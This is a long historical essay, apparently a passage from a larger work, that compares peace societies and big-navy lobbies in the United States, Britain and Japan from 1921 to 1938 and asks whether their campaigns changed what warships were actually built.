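In the United States and Britain, supporters of naval limitation usually had more people behind them, but advocates of a bigger navy had closer ties to the officials who planned the fleet. In Japan the two sides were fairly close until 1931. After that, the navy and its allies were ahead on nearly every measure. The stronger side on each measure was as follows, with a dash where there is too little evidence to say:

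| Country and period | Members | Money | Letters and petitions | Votes or polls | Access to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1921–31 | Limitation | Unclear | Limitation | – | Both |
| United States, 1932–38 | – | – | Limitation, but divided | Big navy | Big navy |
| Britain, 1921–31 | Limitation | – | – | – | Both |
| Britain, 1932–38 | Limitation | – | Limitation | Limitation | Big navy |
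| Japan, 1921–31 | Unclear | Limitation | – | Limitation, on weak evidence | Both |
| Japan, 1932–38 | Big navy | Big navy | Big navy | – | Big navy |

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. There were no national opinion polls until 1935, and campaigners counted their followers in whatever way suited them. The main figures for members and money are:

| Organization | Position | Members | Money |
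|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy League | Build to treaty strength | – | $30,000 a year (1931) |
| American Legion | Build to the treaty ratio | About 600,000 (1925) | – |
| Women's Patriotic Conference | Bigger navy | Over 1 million, with double counting | – |
| National Council for Prevention of War | Limitation | Affiliated societies | – |
| Women's Joint Congressional Committee | Some member societies for limitation | 12 million voters claimed (1924) | – |
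| British Navy League | Bigger navy, except in 1921–22 | Nearly 125,000 (1914) | Gift of £10,000 (1936) |
| League of Nations Union | Limitation | Over 400,000 (1931) | – |
| Navy Association, Japan | Bigger navy | 9,456 (1931); 180,716 (1937) | 25,000 yen from the Navy Ministry (1933) |
| League of Nations Association of Japan | Limitation | – | 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry (1924–25) |

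### The United States

Fanning thinks that opinion on disarmament was perhaps more divided in the United States than in Britain or Japan, and that a great many people took part in the American debate. On one side, Carrie Chapman Catt compared the remaining obstacles to disarmament to a "tangled ball of yarn" that would unravel if people took hold of the right end. On the other, Captain Knox attacked "arm chair pacifists". Because Fanning had no polls, he compared the three countries' pressure groups and the political systems they worked in. This is a sensible method, but we learn much more from it about people who joined such groups than about people who did not.

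The peace side nominally had far more members. When Maud Wood Park protested about the spider web chart in 1924, she claimed to speak for twelve million women voters. Erickson puts the membership of the societies in the Women's Patriotic Conference at just over a million women. But the twelve-to-one ratio is nearly meaningless, because both totals count some women several times. The peace total also included members of parent-teacher associations, and joining one did not mean endorsing a limit on cruisers.

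The American Legion's 600,000 members had at least paid their dues, but many had joined for company or for help with veterans' benefits. Their 1923 convention backed both a stronger navy and a competition for peace plans. The Legion's size therefore shows how many people its officers could reach better than it shows how many wanted more warships.

The peace movement's advantage in letters and petitions is easier to establish. According to Marabell, Frederick Libby believed that the "forces of war" could pressure policy makers because they were organized, and he set out to organize the "forces of peace" in the same way. His National Council used letters, petitions, telegrams and news releases, and at his request its affiliates could flood Congress or the White House with mail. It also had paid lobbyists, and it brought in groups that wanted to avoid war but had never had a voice in Washington.

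The US Navy League also sent a great many letters, but they came mostly from one small office. The letters a congressman received from the National Council's affiliates came from his own voters. He could not tell how strongly those voters felt, though, because many had written at Libby's request.

Both sides had access to officials in the 1920s. Senator Borah was a powerful ally of the peace movement, and even Coolidge sent a friendly letter to a dinner for Jane Addams. According to Time, the US Navy League's executive committee in 1931 included former senator James Wadsworth, former Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Douglas Robinson, and railway magnate Arthur Curtiss James. But Gardiner's quarrel with Hoover showed that friends in the navy were little help against a hostile president, who could order officers to stay silent.

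Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933, had been Assistant Secretary of the Navy under Wilson and was much more sympathetic to the fleet. The peace movement was also dividing. After Japan invaded Manchuria, and as the European order broke down, many internationalists wanted countries to act together against aggressors. Libby cared above all about keeping the United States out of war, and Marabell finds that he lost much of his support as a result. Not all of these internationalists can be counted as opponents of a larger navy, because anyone who wanted the United States to help restrain Japan had a reason to want more ships.

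George Gallup's polls found clear majorities for a larger navy in the later 1930s, but they can't show what Americans had thought of the treaties of 1922 and 1930. Gallup published his first national poll in October 1935, and Japan and Germany looked more dangerous by the later 1930s than they had when the treaties were signed. People who told pollsters they wanted a larger navy might also have preferred a treaty if one had been available.

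### What an income of $30,000 leaves out

The US Navy League and the National Council each had a lot of help that they did not pay for, so comparing their incomes would be misleading, even with perfect accounts from both.

The league's income of $30,000 a year did not include the time of the naval officers who spoke on Navy Day or prepared the building plans that the league promoted, the cost of opening warships to visitors, or the value of having a newspaper publisher on the executive committee. In 1931 Secretary Adams put the navy's annual spending at $375 million. If one ten-thousandth of this went on work that helped the big-navy case, it was worth $37,500, more than the league's whole income. Private campaigning outside the league, such as the shipbuilders' payments to William Shearer, would add to the total.

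The National Council also had resources that did not appear in its accounts. Its affiliates employed their own staff, paid for their own postage and held meetings in churches and clubs, and thousands of volunteers could write letters. The State Department and the White House also promoted the London treaty at public expense. The league's small income therefore shows that it was a small society, but not that the big-navy side as a whole was poor.

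### Britain

Public interest in disarmament grew considerably in Britain between 1921 and the Geneva conference of 1932–34. Fanning finds no strong public demand for disarmament in 1921, and Patrick Kyba calls organized opposition to it "slight" at the time of the conference. Because these judgements describe different years, they don't together show that the public was indifferent.

Ministers had noticed the change by 1927. *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (1994) argues that the general public had come to accept that arms production and competition were largely to blame for the First World War. In April 1927 Lord Salisbury, a Cabinet member, told the Committee of Imperial Defence that the public hoped for relief from the cost of the armed forces. He saw good reasons to reject one of the principles under discussion but thought doing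 so "might be impolitic", particularly because of opinion in England. The Foreign Office also took women's views on disarmament seriously. Fanning's judgement therefore fits the Washington conference much better than the later ones.

The League of Nations Union was easily the larger of the two main British societies. The British Navy League had nearly 125,000 members in more than 150 branches by 1914, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, but it lost members and branches during its disputes in the early 1920s. The union had more than 400,000 members at its peak in 1931, over three times the Navy League's prewar membership.

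Anyone who judged support for naval building by the Navy League's charitable fundraising would greatly overestimate it. The league's fund for the families of men killed at sea had raised more than half a million pounds by 1928, but the league itself had come close to bankruptcy in 1922. People were evidently willing to help sailors' families without paying for a campaign about the size of the fleet.

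In the 1920s, the two sides had more equal access to officials than the Navy League's list of admirals suggests. Lord Cecil, a founder of the League of Nations Union, was a government minister until August 1927 and represented Britain in disarmament talks. When he resigned, the government worried about bad publicity in Britain and the United States. No Navy League leader had a comparable role in the negotiations, although several had been junior ministers.

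The balance changed after 1931, when a coalition dominated by Conservatives took office. The Navy League had good contacts in the party and the Admiralty. It supplied members of Parliament with material for debates, pressed candidates at general elections, and over the interwar years took part in private deputations to two Conservative prime ministers. The union still had friends in every party, but fewer of them could decide what the navy should build.

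In *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, Thompson argues that membership figures alone badly understate the importance of the Navy League and the Air League. He is persuasive about the Air League, which seems never to have had more than 8,000 members but kept air power before Parliament and the press. His other argument, that many peace campaigners thought it necessary to answer the two leagues, is weaker. The League of Nations Union had to deny that it favoured unilateral disarmament because the charge could damage it, whether or not the Navy League persuaded many people of anything else.

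Kyba and Thompson can both be right, because a few societies can exert little public pressure and still have powerful supporters. This was also true of groups outside the big-navy side. The New Commonwealth Society, which wanted an international air police force, had only 1,772 members by 1936, but Winston Churchill was its president.

### What the Peace Ballot measured

The best evidence of mass support for arms limitation in any of the three countries comes from a private referendum in Britain. In a local trial of the idea in 1934, a branch of the League of Nations Union in Ilford, Essex, and the local newspaper asked residents about the League of Nations, the Locarno security treaties, disarmament and the arms trade. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, residents voted overwhelmingly in favour of the League of Nations, and many more people took part than in local elections.

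The union then organized a national version with the help of churches and women's groups. From late 1934 to the middle of 1935, volunteers took ballot papers from door to door. About 11.6 million adults voted, nearly thirty times the union's membership at its peak. The totals for the questions on arms and the use of force were:

| Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement | 10.5 million | 0.9 million |
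| All-round abolition of national military and naval aircraft by international agreement | 9.5 million | 1.7 million |
| A ban, by international agreement, on making and selling arms for private profit | 10.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Military measures, if necessary, to stop one country attacking another | 6.8 million | 2.4 million |

The electorate at the 1935 general election was about 31 million, so the ballot reached nearly two in five voters. This was a remarkable achievement for volunteers, but the respondents were not a random sample. The people who carried the papers round mostly supported the union, and opponents had little reason to fill one in. Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the *Daily Express*, called it the "ballot of blood". Many other people were out, uninterested or never visited.

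The 90 per cent of voters who supported reducing armaments therefore cannot be taken to represent 90 per cent of the country. But even if every non-voter had opposed reduction, its supporters would still have made up about a third of the electorate. The Navy League never showed that its own policy had nearly as much support.

All three of the ballot's questions on armaments specified international agreement. It had no question on whether the Royal Navy was too large or too small, or whether Britain should accept fewer cruisers than it thought it needed. People who thought the navy dangerously weak could therefore vote yes to all three if they wanted other countries to reduce their forces too. A yes vote opposed an arms race, and most members of the Navy League said they did not want one either.

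This may be why the two leagues put up little public opposition. The Navy League called the ballot "misguided" and complained about the wording of its questions. It also agreed with a critic who described the ballot as an attempt to get subscriptions under false pretences. The Air League took comfort from the large number of people who had voted to keep military aircraft.

### Japan

Public support for each side in Japan is harder to measure, especially after 1931. The Minseitō won the election of February 1930 while still promising 70 per cent of American strength. This fits Fanning's description of Japan in the 1920s as a country whose public favoured a strong navy but whose budget required economy. Voters could support both aims as long as the government seemed able to get 70 per cent by negotiation.

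Supporters of international cooperation may have had more money at first. The Foreign Ministry's grant to the League of Nations Association in 1924–25 was four times the Navy Ministry's grant to the Navy Association in 1933. The real difference was smaller, because prices fell between those years and the League of Nations Association had many purposes besides naval limitation.

The two sides were also well matched within the government in 1930. Katō Kanji and the naval staff opposed the treaty, but the cabinet, most of the Navy Ministry's senior officers and sympathizers at court supported it, a level of official backing that most peace movements in other countries could not have expected.

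By the mid-1930s the treaty's opponents were ahead in members, money and access, and also in signatures if the clemency petitions for Inukai's killers are counted. The Navy Association's growth to 180,716 members was mostly the work of the state. Even so, the association was less than half the size of the League of Nations Union at its peak, although Japan had a much larger population than Britain. Going by membership alone, one would have expected the British peace movement to do far better than the Japanese navy.

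### People who wanted both a treaty and a strong navy

Many people wanted both naval limitation and a big navy, so the supporters of each were not two separate groups. The Peace Ballot gives a way to check this. If 10.5 million of the 11.6 million voters favoured reducing armaments, and 6.8 million favoured military measures against an aggressor, at least 5.7 million, or close to half, must have voted for both.

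Churchill thought these voters were contradicting themselves, and complained that the ballot combined reducing arms with "forcible resistance to aggression". But the two are compatible if all countries cut their forces and then act together against any that attacks. People who voted for both did not necessarily want more British warships, but they did need some country to have a navy, since a blockade was one of the main ways to put pressure on an aggressor.

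Political leaders also held both views. Ramsay MacDonald, whose government signed the London treaty, said of the navy, "It is us." Harding convened the Washington conference and then praised Navy Day. Admiral Beatty lent his name to both the League of Nations Union and the Navy League. Churchill spoke for the Navy League against further naval cuts and later led a society for international policing, though at least one historian thinks he mainly used that role to argue for rearmament.

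Navy Weeks, air displays and military tattoos drew millions of spectators in Britain between the wars, and one commentator asked what chance the "feeble propaganda" of the peace societies had against them. This was too pessimistic, because people could enjoy seeing warships without wanting more of them built. Many of the people who took their children to see the fleet probably also filled in a ballot paper for disarmament by agreement.

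A person could want both a treaty and a strong fleet because either could prevent a rival from getting ahead. Building more ships cost more, so most people preferred a treaty if it worked but wanted to keep a strong navy in case it did not. The American Legion took roughly this position when it asked for equality with Britain, and so did the Japanese officers who accepted limits but wanted 70 per cent.

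At the extremes, the women who met at The Hague in 1922 wanted universal disarmament, while Katō Kanji would have preferred no treaty to the one Japan signed. But much of the argument was aimed at people in the middle and concerned practical questions, such as whether a country should build all the ships a treaty allowed, or stop building during negotiations. A campaigner could win on these points without changing anyone's mind about whether treaties were a good idea. The US Navy League understood this when it presented itself as the Washington treaty's defender.

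### Why the larger side was not always the stronger

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson offered a general explanation for why a group's strength may not match its numbers. His argument concerns benefits that everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they helped to obtain them. If a smaller navy lowers taxes, for example, each taxpayer saves even if others did all the campaigning, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. If everyone reasons this way, a large group may do very little about something that nearly all its members want.

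A small group has less of this problem when each member has a lot to gain. Suppose the whole group would gain *V*, one member's share of that gain is *s*, and obtaining it costs *C*. That member would profit from paying the entire cost alone whenever *s* × *V* is greater than *C*. One company in a group of three may well be in this position, but hardly any taxpayer in a nation is.

In 1931 President Hoover cut $58 million from the US Navy's first request for the coming year, or about 47 cents for each person in the country. Someone who gave a dollar to a peace society to save their share would have lost money, even if that dollar alone had secured the whole cut.

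New York Shipbuilding, by contrast, made $2.9 million on a single cruiser, the *Chester*. If an agreement at Geneva threatened that order, the company could have paid Shearer's entire fee of about $46,750 and still expected to gain, as long as he improved its chance of keeping the work by more than 1.6 percentage points. Two other companies shared the fee with it.

Olson's theory also helps explain why the US Navy League was so poor. A shipbuilder would profit from the league's campaign whether or not it gave the league any money. It could spend the money on its own lobbyist instead and have more control over the result. The league therefore had the same problem as the taxpayers, even though its policy would have made a few companies a great deal of money.

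Olson argued that large groups can still organize if they offer their members something nonmembers do not get. The American Legion offered company and help with benefits, and the DAR offered social standing. Once people had joined for these reasons, the leaders could also campaign on defence. On the other side, Libby's National Council found a similar solution. It worked through churches, women's clubs, farm groups and unions that already had members, instead of recruiting millions of people who cared about naval tonnage.

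The theory fits the most committed peace campaigners less well. Jane Addams did not campaign to save herself 47 cents, and the volunteers who delivered ballot papers across Britain gave up their evenings for no personal gain. Knox and Lord Lloyd were not acting mainly for money either. Olson accepted that his account was less useful for religious and philanthropic causes. People with strong beliefs will often do work that a selfish person would leave to others, which is how the peace movement became so large.

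Naval officers had both strong beliefs and a direct interest. More ships meant more commands and promotions, and limitation had already damaged careers in Japan. Officers did not have to raise money to make their case inside the government, because studying the fleet and asking for ships was part of their job. The General Board drew up a building programme every year. Most voters thought about cruisers only when a conference was in the news, and peace societies had to persuade them to care again each time.

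## Did the campaigns change what was built?

The US Navy League began asking for a fleet at treaty strength in 1922, but the United States did not start building one in earnest until 1933. By then the league had lost its president and many of its members in the quarrel with Hoover, so building began when the campaign for it was unusually weak. The league's earlier work may still have helped. Judging its influence fairly requires comparing each decision with what the big-navy side wanted at the time and considering what else could have caused it.

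Every American warship needed two decisions. Congress authorized the ship, usually in a bill from the naval affairs committees, and then had to provide the money separately. Between July 1919 and the summer of 1938 it passed only five bills authorizing new warships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1938). The main American measures up to 1934 were:

| Date | Measure | Ships | Cost | Outcome |
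|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1924 | First cruiser act | 8 cruisers, 6 river gunboats | About $150 million, with battleship repairs | Passed |
| February 1927 | Money to start three of those cruisers | 3 cruisers | $450,000 at once | Senate 49–27, House 208–172 |
| 1927–28 | Navy's proposal after Geneva | 71 ships | $725 million | Withdrawn |
| February 1929 | Second cruiser act | 15 cruisers, 1 aircraft carrier | Up to $274 million | Senate 68–12 |
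| Before 1933 | Replacement bill | Mostly destroyers and submarines, 4 carriers | – | Senate 44–21, no action in the House |
| June 1933 | Allocation from relief funds | 32 ships | $238 million | Roosevelt's decision |
| March 1934 | Vinson–Trammell Act | Everything the treaties allowed | No money included | Passed |

### Eight cruisers, and a fight over three of them

The General Board had asked for sixteen cruisers in 1923. The bill before Congress the next year provided for eight, and it passed the Senate partly by luck. Time reported that two opponents, William King of Utah and William Borah of Idaho, meant to stop it. But King had stepped out of the chamber when the clerk read the title, and nobody objected. The bill then stalled for six months before it became law.

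Congress at first funded only two of the eight, according to Columbia University's *Labor History The BNY in the Inter-War Era*. By the end of 1926 work was under way or planned on five. Coolidge wanted to postpone the other three, hoping this would help bring the naval powers to a new agreement. Admiral Edward Eberle, the chief of naval operations, told the House Naval Affairs Committee that the navy's condition was perilous, Time reported.

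Congress sided with the admiral. The Senate voted 49 to 27 to start the three ships, according to Voteview's *69th Congress > Senate > Vote 181*, and the House agreed by 208 to 172, according to Voteview's *69th Congress > House > Vote 102*. The big-navy side had won ships against the wishes of a president who was about to call a disarmament conference. If eighteen House members had switched sides, it would have lost. Lobbying could easily have decided a vote this close, but so could Eberle's testimony, the shipyards' need for work, or the cruisers that Britain and Japan were already building. The roll call doesn't show how much each mattered.

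### How seventy-one ships became sixteen

After the Geneva conference failed in August 1927, the General Board drew up the largest building programme since 1916, and Coolidge backed it. It consisted of twenty-five heavy cruisers, thirty-two submarines, nine destroyers and flotilla leaders, and five aircraft carriers.

The navy may not have expected to get all of this. A pro-navy writer for the U.S. Naval Institute argued at the time that other countries would agree to limits only if the United States was outbuilding them, as it had been in 1921. By that reasoning, a very large programme would be useful even if Congress never paid for it, because it would give the British a reason to negotiate.

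Peace groups attacked the bill immediately. The Federal Council of Churches asked its federation in each city to send a hundred telegrams from leading citizens, and the American Friends Service Committee flooded Congress and the White House with mail. Frederick Libby's National Council for Prevention of War hired two experienced lobbyists, one of whom had worked for the Anti-Saloon League. After eight weeks Fred Britten of the House Naval Affairs Committee announced that the bill was withdrawn, and the navy proposed fifteen cruisers and one carrier instead.

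Fanning thinks the peace groups probably helped to force this retreat. Britten, who disliked them and had no reason to exaggerate their importance, came close to admitting it. When a New York congressman asked him whether the groups had affected the size of the bill, Britten avoided a direct answer but said the new version followed considerable opposition from "so-called peace societies, pacifists, and communistic societies".

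The British government had also been making the first bill harder to defend. It postponed two cruisers from its 1927 programme and cancelled another in January 1928, possibly in the hope of restraining the Americans. The bill's cost also mattered to an American administration that prided itself on economy. The navy gave up all the submarines, all the destroyers and four of the five carriers, which cut the price by about 62 per cent, but it kept fifteen of the twenty-five cruisers, the ships the admirals had fought over at Geneva. The protest therefore did much more to reduce the bill's cost than to change its main purpose. Even so, the peace movement's protest is probably the clearest case in the 1920s of a public campaign changing an American building plan.

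### Who passed the 1929 act?

The smaller bill had a broad set of supporters, some of whom spent much of their effort attacking its opponents. After William Hull, a professor at Swarthmore College, testified against the first bill, Britten invited a DAR official to recommend a resolution asking the college to dismiss him. She agreed, and added that her society would gladly give Hull to any other country that wanted him. The head of the American Legion called Libby and his colleagues "white-livered yellow people". Britten told the House that WILPF was a "real menace" to the government.

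William Howard Gardiner did the more useful work. The House passed the bill in 1928, but the Senate postponed it until its next session, giving the US Navy League months to campaign. Gardiner made repeated trips to the Capitol with reports and statistics from naval officers. He compared American trade with Britain's and pointed out that the United States, too, was a net importer of food. He said little against Japan. Japan had a smaller navy, and the people most hostile to the country lived on the West Coast, where most already supported the fleet.

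Many businessmen had also changed their minds. In 1922 many had wanted naval limitation because they expected it to lower their taxes, but by 1927 Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon had already cut their taxes without it. Fanning finds that small manufacturers still paid little attention to the issue, but that bankers criticized the government's handling of Geneva and many businessmen now saw the navy as protection for overseas trade. The bill's supporters no longer had to overcome a strong business lobby for lower spending.

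Events abroad helped these campaigners a great deal. In the summer of 1928 Britain and France agreed privately on a formula that would limit heavy cruisers, the type the Americans wanted, and leave smaller ones unlimited. The news infuriated the American government. Frank Kellogg, the Secretary of State, concluded within days that the best answer was to pass the naval bill as soon as possible.

The bill's opponents thought this was decisive. Laura Puffer Morgan, a lobbyist for Libby's council, told a British colleague that the agreement had made the navy's case "infinitely stronger". Oswald Garrison Villard, the pacifist editor of *The Nation*, wrote to Ramsay MacDonald that everyone in Washington expected the bill to go through "just to give the Britishers what's coming to them". Losing campaigners may prefer to blame foreign governments, but both wrote privately, and the bill's supporters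 gave similar reasons. Charles Abernathy of North Carolina told the House he would have voted against new ships if the Geneva conference had not failed. Dorothy Detzer of WILPF put more weight on divisions among the peace groups and on shipbuilders who needed contracts. Fanning thinks she underestimated the anger over Geneva and the Anglo-French agreement.

The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 12 in early February 1929. It had earlier refused to reduce the number of cruisers to nine, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Race*. It also ignored Coolidge, who accepted the ships but objected to a clause requiring the navy to start them all within three years. *Time* noted that most of the opponents came from inland states, as was usual with naval bills.

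The margin was so large that Gardiner's lobbying is unlikely to have decided whether the bill passed. He may have had more effect on its terms. Keeping fifteen cruisers and the time limit was a success for the big-navy side, particularly against the president's wishes, but a majority angry with Britain might have insisted on both without him.

The success was also easy to undo. U.S. Congress' *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) allowed five cruisers a year at up to $17 million each and a carrier at up to $19 million, but it let the president suspend any of the ships if the United States signed a new naval treaty. Congress also asked him to seek one. The day after signing the act, Coolidge requested only about half the starting money that congressional leaders wanted, according to Papers Past's *Coolidge Disregards Desire Of Congress*. Hoover postponed three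 of the cruisers that summer. In April 1930, the London treaty limited the United States to eighteen large cruisers. Congress had authorized twenty-three in 1924 and 1929, so the big-navy side lost five of the fifteen it had won in February 1929.

### The Senate and the London treaty

The treaty gave big-navy senators a direct chance to block a limit. Approval required two-thirds of the senators voting, so twenty-three of the sixty-seven who voted in July 1930 could have stopped it. Only nine voted against it. Andrade's 1966 thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes the nine as mostly the Senate's strongest advocates of naval expansion.

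The US Navy League had not asked the Senate to reject the treaty, so this vote is not quite a test of its influence. It had asked for amendments and reservations, and the Senate considered several:

- Frederick Hale of Maine wanted it to declare that Japan's 70 per cent in the smaller classes was only a temporary expedient.
- Hiram Johnson of California claimed a right to build heavy cruisers whatever the treaty said.
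- George Moses of New Hampshire and Hiram Bingham of Connecticut wanted more freedom under the escalator clause, which let a country exceed its limits if another signatory had done so.
- David Walsh of Massachusetts proposed to state that the United States intended to build its full allowance by 1936.

Andrade thinks the Johnson and Moses–Bingham reservations would have invalidated the treaty, and that their sponsors probably meant them to. Walsh's reservation would have left the treaty intact and committed the country to what the US Navy League and the General Board wanted most. The Senate had already rejected a resolution in the same terms by a large majority, and the reservation failed too.

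On one point, the objectors' questions even made the treaty stricter. Several admirals had said that the United States could replace old light cruisers with heavy ones. The three governments settled the doubt by exchanging notes agreeing that only a light cruiser could replace a light cruiser.

A senator could reasonably vote for the treaty whether he hoped for more ships or fewer. It allowed the United States to build far more than it had, relations with Japan were good, and the Depression made any promise of economy attractive. The fifty-eight votes in favour therefore do not show that those senators wanted a small navy. The fate of the building bills is better evidence, and on those the big-navy side did worse. In May 1930 Britten introduced a bill to reach treaty strength at a cost of more than $500 million, and Congress took no action. The following winter both naval affairs committees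 approved a much smaller programme, costing $90.6 million, but Congress adjourned without passing it. The main exception was money for eleven destroyers, of which Hoover's administration later chose to build only five.

Andrade calls Hoover's attitude a decisive factor. The House leadership was not eager to build either. Will Wood, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, met Hoover on 12 September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria. He told reporters afterwards that there was no need to build to treaty strength and that "no wars are on now and no wars are in sight".

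### Ships as unemployment relief

The invasion of Manchuria alarmed American naval officers and gave them a much better argument for building ships, but it did not immediately lead to new ones. Before Hoover left office, the Senate passed a bill to replace old destroyers and submarines and build four carriers. The House took no action on it, according to a wartime U.S. Senate document. A law about unemployment brought the large orders in June 1933, twenty-one months after the invasion.

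The National Industrial Recovery Act created a fund for public works and allowed the president to spend some of it on warships. The day after it passed, Roosevelt set aside $238 million for thirty-two of them, including two aircraft carriers. *Ship Shaping* (Carroll, 2024) traces the idea to naval officers who began discussing shipbuilding as relief work in 1932. Hoover's administration turned them down. That December Carl Vinson of Georgia, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, took the proposal to Roosevelt, then president-elect. Rear Admiral Emory Land later claimed that he, some other officers and the committee's chief clerk had got the words "ships and aircraft" written into the relief bills.

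Land may have exaggerated his own role in his memoirs, but the timing suggests that somebody had laid plans beforehand. Roosevelt approved the money before he had appointed a permanent head of public works and before his budget director, Lewis Douglas, could object. Harold Ickes, who got the public works job, thought that naval building did little for most of the unemployed, and he would probably have refused the money.

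Japan was in Manchuria and the shipyards were short of work in both 1932 and 1933, so neither fact alone can explain why Hoover refused and Roosevelt agreed. Under Hoover, who wanted to balance the budget, the Depression had been an argument against warships. It became an argument for them under Roosevelt, who liked the navy and was willing to spend heavily on relief. Roosevelt probably wanted the ships because of foreign danger, and unemployment allowed him to get them without a separate debate on naval policy.

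The shipbuilders also argued that building warships would create jobs. Their trade association, the National Council of American Shipbuilders, told *The New York Times* in August 1933 that private yards would spend $105 million of their $130 million share on labour and that every state would benefit. It collected figures on what each state sold to shipyards, including bed linen and curtains, so that it could show a congressman from South Dakota that his constituents supplied brass, zinc and paint. It later claimed that it had never urged Congress to build any warships.

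Carroll credits officers, congressmen and industry, as well as Roosevelt, for the 1933 money, and does not mention the US Navy League. This omission is only weak evidence that the League had little influence, because the paper is about Congress and industry. But a small society that had just been publicly humiliated is unlikely to have had more influence on Roosevelt than an admiral he had known since the First World War.

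### The Vinson–Trammell Act

In January 1934 Vinson introduced a bill authorizing the navy to build up to the treaty limits and to replace ships as they became too old. The US Navy League had been asking for this, but the navy itself seems to have written the bill. Land later claimed that he had helped Vinson's staff write it, while Admiral William Standley, the chief of naval operations, said that Navy Department staff wrote it for him. Carroll finds that the evidence favours Standley's account. A bill from the Navy Department would have needed Douglas's approval. By introducing the bill as his own, Vinson forced the administration to take a position.

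Roosevelt knew about the bill but kept his distance in public. Asked about it shortly before Vinson introduced it, he replied, "I never heard of it at all, except what I read in the papers." Senator Gerald Nye was preparing his attack on the arms industry, Roosevelt needed the support of progressive senators who opposed armaments, and he preferred to let Vinson take the blame.

The debate was mainly about Japan. Supporters said that Japan's near-equality with the American fleet would encourage aggression, while opponents feared an arms race and demanded to know whom the navy expected to fight. Jobs also mattered, because the ships Roosevelt ordered in 1933 had created about 20,000 of them in shipbuilding districts, and they would disappear without new orders.

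The bill passed in March, but it provided no money. Spending on new ships over the next few years shows where the money came from:

| Fiscal year | Regular naval funds | Emergency relief funds | Relief funds as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | $43.0 million | $28.5 million | 40% |
| 1935 | $38.9 million | $98.8 million | 72% |
| 1936 | $78.9 million | $108.0 million | 58% |
| 1937 | $152.8 million | $35.1 million | 19% |

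Almost 60 per cent of the money over the first three years came from funds that Congress had voted to relieve unemployment, although these figures leave out some naval construction. The big-navy side did not need to win an argument in Congress about sea power to get that part of the fleet built.

The act also changed how later decisions were made. Until 1934, anyone who wanted to stop a new class of ships could fight its authorization in the whole House, as the peace groups had in 1928. Now Congress had authorized everything in advance. Only the annual request for money remained, and the appropriations committees usually trimmed it a little and approved it. Gerald Boileau, a Wisconsin congressman, warned that Congress would "never again have anything to say about the number of ships". He exaggerated, since Congress could still refuse the money. But the peace movement was good at flooding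 Congress with letters before an important vote, and the act left fewer such votes.

### What the shipyards could change

Local interests had a more visible effect on where the navy built its ships, and sometimes on what kind it built. The 1929 act had already reserved every other cruiser for a government yard. In 1934 Nye and his allies restored a similar rule for half of all warships, and Charles Tobey of New Hampshire added a 10 per cent limit on private builders' profits. Homer Bone of Washington also argued for the equal split, which suited both his criticism of the arms makers and the interests of his constituents, since the Puget Sound navy yard was in his state.

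Other members were just as open about it. Charles Wolverton, a New Jersey Republican, mentioned in his speech for the bill that New York Shipbuilding's yard was in his district. John McGrath of California asked why the navy had left two private yards in San Francisco idle. Vinson reminded him that the Mare Island navy yard, across the bay, had work, but McGrath's constituents could not commute there. One of the San Francisco yards, Bethlehem's, received two destroyers in 1936.

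The navy yard at Charleston, South Carolina, is the best example of lobbying that changed what the navy built. The navy thought the yard unnecessary, but both South Carolina senators had powerful committee posts, and one of them, James Byrnes, oversaw the navy's regular budget in the Senate. They secured relief money for the yard, which could build nothing larger than a destroyer. The navy gave it six destroyers to build and also ordered a gunboat, which Carroll says would have been of little use in a Pacific war. The lobbyists wanted work for Charleston rather than gunboats in particular.

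It is harder to show that shipyards changed the total. The House passed a further naval expansion in 1938 by 294 to 100, and Carroll's maps show that almost all the New England Republicans who supported it represented places within commuting distance of a naval shipyard. This is good evidence that yards influenced votes, although people on the coast had other reasons to care about the navy, such as overseas trade and fear of attack. But a majority of 194 did not depend on a few New England Republicans. Vinson, who did more for naval building than anyone else in Congress, had hardly any naval industry in his district.

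### Baldwin's warning and the British White Papers

The strongest evidence that ministers took the British Navy League seriously is a remark Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, made in Cabinet in June 1934. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had proposed large cuts to the army and navy so the government could spend more on the air force. Baldwin warned colleagues how the league might respond in Parliament and in the country. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* takes the warning as a sign that ministers were well aware of the league's influence.

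Baldwin's warning is better evidence than the league's own claims, because he had no reason to advertise the league in a private meeting. But he was talking about how to divide defence spending between the services, not whether to accept a naval treaty. He had also long been sympathetic to the league's cause, and had welcomed its campaign for the Singapore base in 1924. Politicians often mention outside opposition when they already dislike a proposal. And if Chamberlain had pressed ahead, the Admiralty and many Conservative MPs would have resisted with or without the league. The warning shows that the league could make naval cuts more awkward, but not that it prevented any.

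In late 1935 the league was still complaining about reductions in the navy, so it had evidently not won the full treaty tonnage it had demanded since 1930. The government changed course in its defence White Papers of March 1935 and March 1936. The league claimed "a large measure of credit" for the first and an even bigger part in the second.

The second White Paper used one of the league's oldest arguments, that Britain depended on the navy for its food and raw materials. But the Admiralty had made the same argument for decades and was much closer to the drafting. Lord Lloyd was also more cautious at first than the league's annual report, telling his committee that the league's propaganda had had "some effect in rousing public opinion and encouraging the Government". This is believable, though nobody could measure the effect.

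German rearmament explains the timing much better. Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933, and in the spring of 1935 the world learned that it had an air force and was building submarines. Japan's departure from the treaty system meant that Britain might face two naval enemies at once. The British government would have had strong reasons to rearm even without the league.

The Admiralty also had its own plan. The historian Joseph Maiolo, whom Thompson cites, argues that the agreements of 1935 and 1936 helped prevent a naval race from starting before Britain was ready to win it, and that the Admiralty followed the 1936 agreement with a great burst of building. The league had attacked the 1935 agreement and campaigned against further limits during the talks that produced the 1936 one, so it received its ships as part of a policy it had only half supported.

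### Did campaigners do more to block limits than to win ships?

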